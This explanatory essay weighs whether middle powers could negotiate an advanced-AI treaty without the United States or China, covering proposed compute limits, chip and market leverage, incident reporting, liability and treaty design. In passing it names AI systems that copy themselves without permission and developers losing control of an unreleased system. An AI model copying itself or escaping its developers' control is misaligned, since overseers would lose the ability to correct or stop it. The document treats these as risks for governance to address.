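Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and drafted a treaty based on them. It would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Auditors would examine each model and its developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because companies could keep building larger models as long as the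 auditors were satisfied. A network of such institutes has existed since 2024, with the United States and Britain, but not China, among its founders. Its members share research and testing methods, but the network has no power to stop a company's training run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants to halt AI development before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. Its researchers drafted a treaty for this purpose, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead, and other states would join them. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Epoch AI, a research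 institute, estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twenty times the limit. Existing models could stay in use.

Since the two leaders would not trust each other, much of the MIRI draft deals with verification. Members would locate AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. They would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise developers could reach dangerous capabilities below the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

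*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues, 2025) starts from that problem and proposes that states other than the United States and China form an agreement first. Members would agree not to develop superintelligence and would use trade restrictions and export controls to make staying out more expensive, even for those two countries. The agreement would work like a climate club, with a ban instead of a carbon price.

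The Global Call for AI Red Lines is less detailed but sets a deadline. Campaigners launched it during the General Assembly's opening week in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. Maria Ressa, the Nobel laureate who announced it, now sits on the UN's scientific panel. The campaigners want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They give examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but leave governments to choose the forum and decide the final list.

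Some of these lines would be easier to agree on than others. Many governments already say that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a ban on self-copying systems would hardly affect most companies if they do not want to build them. A rule against all autonomous weapons would face the same opposition as in the CCW. With less than a month of 2026 left, no group of states has opened negotiations on any such list.

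## Could a treaty on advanced AI be negotiated without the United States or China?

Governments could start treaty talks on advanced AI without the United States or China as soon as enough of them wanted to, either by winning a mandate in the UN General Assembly or by convening a stand-alone process. Britain is a possible host. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised UK leadership on a global AI agreement and that Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027.

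They could probably agree on a text too, though its content would depend on which governments took part. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported the declaration that Finland and Norway led in September 2026, and all four want controls on the most advanced models. Many of the governments that voted for Russia's draft in November care more about access to the technology. A text for both groups would probably have to combine safety duties with promises of help.

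It is much less clear that the treaty would reduce the risk, because its members would be writing rules for an industry based mostly in the United States and China, neither of which had joined.

### Where companies build advanced AI

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18 per cent is in other countries, but American companies probably own a good part of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

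The companies that train the most capable models are even more concentrated. Poleg, using Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. The nearest exception is the French company Mistral, which released a model in October 2026 that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Other countries are unlikely to close the gap by spending more. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts American private investment in AI at about $286 billion in 2025, and projects that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026.

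Chip production is different because neither the United States nor China controls all of it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which uses German mirrors and lasers. American companies design most of the chips. Epoch estimates that China's main producer, Huawei, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

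### What other countries could withhold

The table gives rough estimates of how quickly each kind of leverage would work.

| Leverage | Who holds it | How fast it would act | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment and components | The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and others | Finished chips: weeks. New machines: years | US export rules that reach foreign factories; Chinese controls on rare earths |
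| Data-centre sites | Countries with about 18 per cent of AI computing power | Days, if they cut the electricity | A halt to chip deliveries; companies move the work |
| Market access | The EU, India, Japan and other large markets | At once when a rule applies, but passing it may take years | Tariffs, or loss of access to the best models |
| Talent | Countries that train researchers | Years | Higher pay and easier visas |
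| Jurisdiction over deployment | Every government, on its own territory | Weeks, if the law already exists | Trade threats; companies withhold products |

ASML looks like the strongest example, since it is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan asked former senior American and Dutch officials how much this monopoly had helped the Netherlands between 2022 and 2024, when Washington wanted ASML to stop selling an older type of machine to China.

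The Dutch introduced controls in June 2023 but licensed more shipments until the following January, a slow timetable they had agreed with the United States in advance. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29 per cent in 2023. The Dutch revoked some of the licences after American officials complained. In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over further ASML models, and the Dutch brought their rules into line a year later.

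The former American officials had held back mostly to keep allies' support, and none cited fear of Dutch retaliation. One reason is that ASML gets its light sources from San Diego and builds its most advanced machines under an American licence. Dylan concludes that a country in this position has real leverage only if the stronger power cannot easily replace what the country supplies, would lose more from a cut-off than the supplier would, and cannot break the supplier's resistance by escalating in areas such as finance or defence.

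This was a single negotiation, in which the Dutch bargained alone with an American administration that liked working with allies. A coalition that included Germany, Japan and South Korea could spread the harm from retaliation among its members, but ASML's machines would still contain American parts.

The chip lever has other problems. New factories take years to build, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out, so withholding new machines would limit future chip supply but leave today's data centres running. Taiwan could stop deliveries of finished chips much faster, but it relies on American support against China, and it could not easily join a treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Export restrictions also weaken the lever by encouraging stockpiling, substitution and rival supply chains, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical,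 and Social Transformation* (2026) explains.

A coalition that cut off both powers equally would mostly hurt American companies and their suppliers, because China has been unable to buy ASML's best machines since 2019. Washington would probably treat this as help for Beijing. China could also retaliate. In 2025 it introduced export controls on rare earth elements that cover even foreign products with trace amounts of Chinese material, according to Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*.

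Controlling market access avoids some of these difficulties, because a government can set conditions on what companies sell without making anything itself. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU to let AI companies into their markets only after independent audits and pre-release tests. The threat of exclusion works if the companies value access to these markets more than customers there value the models.

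In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two of its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes the episode as a reminder of how far other countries depend on American decisions. If a coalition had threatened to refuse those models that month, it would have been threatening the United States with a loss of foreign customers that the government had already imposed itself.

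Data-centre sites and talent give other countries less to bargain with. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will own about 5 per cent of AI computing power and the rest of the world, outside the United States and China, about 11 per cent. A host country can shut down a data centre, but the owner can usually run the same work in the United States. Researchers can also move abroad, and the governments that trained them have few ways to bring them back.

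Legal authority over deployment is more dependable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) studies jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They can influence how companies deploy a model and what its developer must demonstrate before deployment, though they cannot regulate how companies create it.

A coalition would also have to stay together under pressure from both the United States and China. The United States leads a supply-chain group called Pax Silica, and 29 countries have signed up as founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Singapore is considering joining the Chinese one. But according to Business Standard, the State Department has said that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while they engage substantively in initiatives with a competing vision. The department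 could easily describe a treaty that restricted American companies as one of those initiatives.

### Four subjects for a treaty

| Subject | Useful without the two powers? | Can members verify it? | Can non-parties undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on building superintelligence | Only as pressure on others | Fairly well among members, poorly outside | Yes, completely |
| Limits on large training runs | A little | Fairly well on members' territory | Yes, by training larger models |
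| Incident reporting and shared evaluation | Yes | Partly, since companies may hide incidents | No, but they can withhold information |
| Rules on use and liability | Yes, at home | Yes, through regulators and courts | Partly, when the harm comes from abroad |

Members of a coalition without the United States or China could easily obey a ban on superintelligence, but their obedience would change very little, because none of them hosts a company that is close to building it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. A ban that covered neither country would delay the leading companies only if it put pressure on them.

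Amadori and colleagues design their agreement around such pressure. Members would restrict trade with outsiders and respond to more dangerous research with sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would act together so that any retaliation would fall on all of them. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population.

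The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions, by rough current figures. But GDP and population do not measure what a coalition could withhold from a superpower, and a coalition could qualify without including the main chip suppliers. Joint action also would not stop the United States from threatening members one by one, as it did in the shipping talks.

Amadori and colleagues accept that a superpower might put up with complete isolation if it thought superintelligence was within reach. In extreme cases, their plan would let treaty members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. This is the least convincing part of the plan. The UN Charter allows self-defence against armed attacks, but training a model does not resemble one, and the likely targets, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

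Limits on training runs are easier to check, since large runs need thousands of specialised chips. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed limits ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the MIRI draft would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. The draft allows at most sixteen Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Each chip can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in practice, so sixteen would need about two years to reach the draft's limit.

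Members could therefore police their own data centres reasonably well, but tracking chips across borders is harder. Epoch estimates that smugglers got between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls, with a middle estimate of 660,000. One per cent of that middle estimate, in a single cluster, could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two days.

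If the United States or China adopted stricter rules, a limit in other countries would at least stop companies from moving their training there to avoid those rules. Until then, an American or Chinese company can train a larger model at home, and if it publishes the model for anyone to download, the model will reach the coalition's members too.

Incident reporting is useful from the start, because each member learns from the others' accidents. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) discusses a Costa Rican suggestion that willing countries agree by 2027 on common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports they can exchange. Britain is considering a law that would make companies report serious incidents. A treaty could extend this duty to companies in every member country and protect employees who report what their company has hidden.

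Countries outside the treaty could limit this work, though they could not undo it. The most serious incidents may happen inside American or Chinese companies before a model is released, and a foreign regulator would learn of them only if the company, an employee or a victim reported them. Members could require test results as a condition of sale, but this would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

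Another problem with shared evaluation is that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute on this point, and note that rewording a prompt can significantly change a result. A model that answers questions about biology also may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Members could still use shared tests to spot dangerous models and avoid repeating one another's work.

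Governments can already regulate the use of AI in their own hospitals, banks and police forces. A treaty would add most on liability, or who pays when an AI system causes harm. If members agreed to enforce one another's court judgments, a victim in Kenya could claim against a developer's assets in Germany. Compliance would be fairly simple to verify, because victims have a reason to bring cases and courts can demand documents.

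This would not work against a company with no assets in any member country, or against a criminal who had downloaded and altered a free model. It would also come too late for the worst accidents. But if the members bought enough AI services, developers would have a financial reason to test their systems better everywhere, including in the United States.

The subjects that a partial coalition handles best therefore leave out much of the danger that makes people want a treaty. Liability rules in thirty countries could reduce fraud and faulty medical advice a good deal, but would do little to stop a company elsewhere from losing control of an unreleased system.

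### Could the negotiators keep up?

Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. The last column shows how much capacity would grow at that rate if negotiations took as long as those on earlier treaties.

| Treaty | Counted from | Time to adoption | Growth in AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban | UN mandate, December 2016 | Under 7 months | 1.9 times |
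| Landmine ban | Canada's invitation, October 1996 | Under 12 months | 3 times |
| Climate convention | UN mandate, December 1990 | Under 18 months | 5 times |
| Nuclear test ban | Start of talks, January 1994 | 2 years 8 months | 24 times |
| Cybercrime convention | UN mandate, December 2019 | 5 years | 390 times |
| Arms Trade Treaty | First UN resolution, December 2006 | 6 years 4 months | 1,900 times |

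The larger figures are illustrations, not forecasts. CNAS reports that chip production became a binding constraint in 2026, so growth may slow. A model's abilities also depend on its data and algorithms, not only on computing capacity. Even so, a coalition that took as long as the cybercrime negotiators would probably produce a text about systems that companies no longer used.

One advantage of leaving out the United States and China is that a like-minded group can draft a treaty quickly. But governments must then ratify it, which takes more months or years.

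Fixed numbers would become outdated fastest, because a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would allow more dangerous models each year as algorithms improved. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise such limits as often as every couple of months. Parliaments don't ratify amendments that quickly, so the treaty should let a technical body change the numbers unless a set share of the members objects.

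### The case for starting anyway

The best reason to start negotiating without the United States or China is that a crisis may suddenly make both willing to accept rules, and they would then need a text. In 2001, for example, the Security Council took the core rules of its resolution on terrorist financing from a convention that very few states had ratified. A treaty on advanced AI could similarly go unused for years and then supply the rules in a crisis.

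On this argument, careful drafting matters more than wide membership. The Council could use the financing convention because the convention defined offences precisely. A short declaration against dangerous AI would be less useful to officials who had a week to decide which data centres to inspect.

Supporters also hope to establish a norm that makes it embarrassing for companies and governments to build systems that most countries have renounced. Past weapons bans give limited support to this hope, since stigma has worked best on weapons that armies could do without. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that he does not think the United States could do without advanced AI. Investors and researchers may be easier to influence than governments.

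A coalition would have more bargaining power than its members have separately. If thirty countries required the same safety tests, a developer could run them once and sell in all thirty, and the United States would find it harder to win exemptions from one government at a time. We have little direct evidence for this. The ASML case suggests that one country with a very strong position gets less than it expects, but no large group of countries has tried the same thing.

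Finally, a trigger clause would make it cheap to try, although the treaty would do nothing until enough states had joined.

### The case for waiting

A treaty that leaves out the leading developers could make people feel safer than they are. Voters might hear that fifty countries had banned superintelligence and assume that someone was enforcing the ban. Politicians could then turn to other subjects. I know of no study that has measured this effect for treaties. Sponsors could reduce it by describing the treaty honestly, but they would be tempted to oversell it, particularly if members gave up nothing by joining.

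Members could also lose access to the best models. With an order in June 2026, the US government showed that it could cut off foreigners quickly, and Winter-Levy and colleagues expect more aggressive restrictions if progress speeds up. That order had nothing to do with a treaty and hit countries that had done nothing to provoke it, so governments that avoid a treaty to protect their access may lose it anyway. Joining would still be riskier, because a government that wanted to punish the treaty's members would know which countries they were.

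Talks could also harden American opposition. There is less American goodwill to lose than there was under Biden. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. But a year later the same administration agreed to discuss superintelligence with China, so it seems to object mainly to the forum. A coalition that started with trade penalties might turn it against the subject too.

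The most serious objection is that these talks could distract from those between the United States and China, which have most of the technology. The bilateral talks would suffer if either power could claim that a rival treaty was settling the subject, or demand that its partners oppose the other's version. So far there is little progress to disrupt. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Gideon Rachman wrote in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that they had agreed nothing of significance.

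Treaty talks among a coalition of other countries need not compete with talks between the United States and China. Most of the coalition's members would not take part in the US–China talks, so they would not be diverting diplomats from them. Joining the coalition would be riskier for Britain, Japan and others whose influence in Washington depends on being trusted there, and they might do more good by privately pressing for a US–China agreement.

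These objections are strongest against an early ban with trade penalties. They are much weaker against reporting and liability rules, because members would promise only what they can deliver and the United States would have less reason to retaliate. Companies might still complain about the cost, and the American government has threatened tariffs over smaller matters.

### How to keep the door open

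A coalition could put rules on reporting, shared testing and liability in a main treaty that took effect after a modest number of ratifications. It could negotiate the harder rules, limits on training runs, at the same time but put them in a protocol that took effect only once more countries joined. Members would get some benefit from the main treaty right away, and the limits would already be negotiated when more countries joined.

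A protocol threshold based on share of the world's computing power would reflect influence over AI better than one based on GDP, but the current distribution of computing power would turn it into a veto. Members could not reach any figure above about 18 per cent unless the United States or China joined, and could not exceed about 28 per cent without the United States. That is reasonable for a limit on training runs, which would achieve little without the United States, but it would be a mistake for incident reporting.

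Drafters could avoid the deadlock of the nuclear test-ban treaty by adding a review after five years. If the protocol still hadn't met its threshold for entry into force, two-thirds of the ratifying states could lower the threshold or bring the protocol into force among themselves.

Neither the United States nor China will want to accept limits before the other does. The treaty could let each ratify on the condition that its obligations begin only when the other's do. When France and Britain joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare, they likewise made their obligations reciprocal, accepting them only towards other parties. For AI, the condition would also have to cover inspections, since each side would want to see the other's data centres before it stopped its own training runs.

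A coalition that wants the United States and China to take part should let any state join by accepting the treaty's existing duties, with no veto over new members like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention. It could also invite American and Chinese experts to help write technical standards before their governments decide whether to join. If the two countries publish definitions for their incident channel, the coalition could use them.

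The United States and China would probably still want a say in rules that others had written. The MIRI draft gives them the first two seats on an executive council that can later admit others. A coalition that started without them could instead reserve two seats for them, with a full vote on future limits from the day they join. To stop them from using those votes to dismantle the treaty, the coalition could require a two-thirds majority to weaken any duty already in force.
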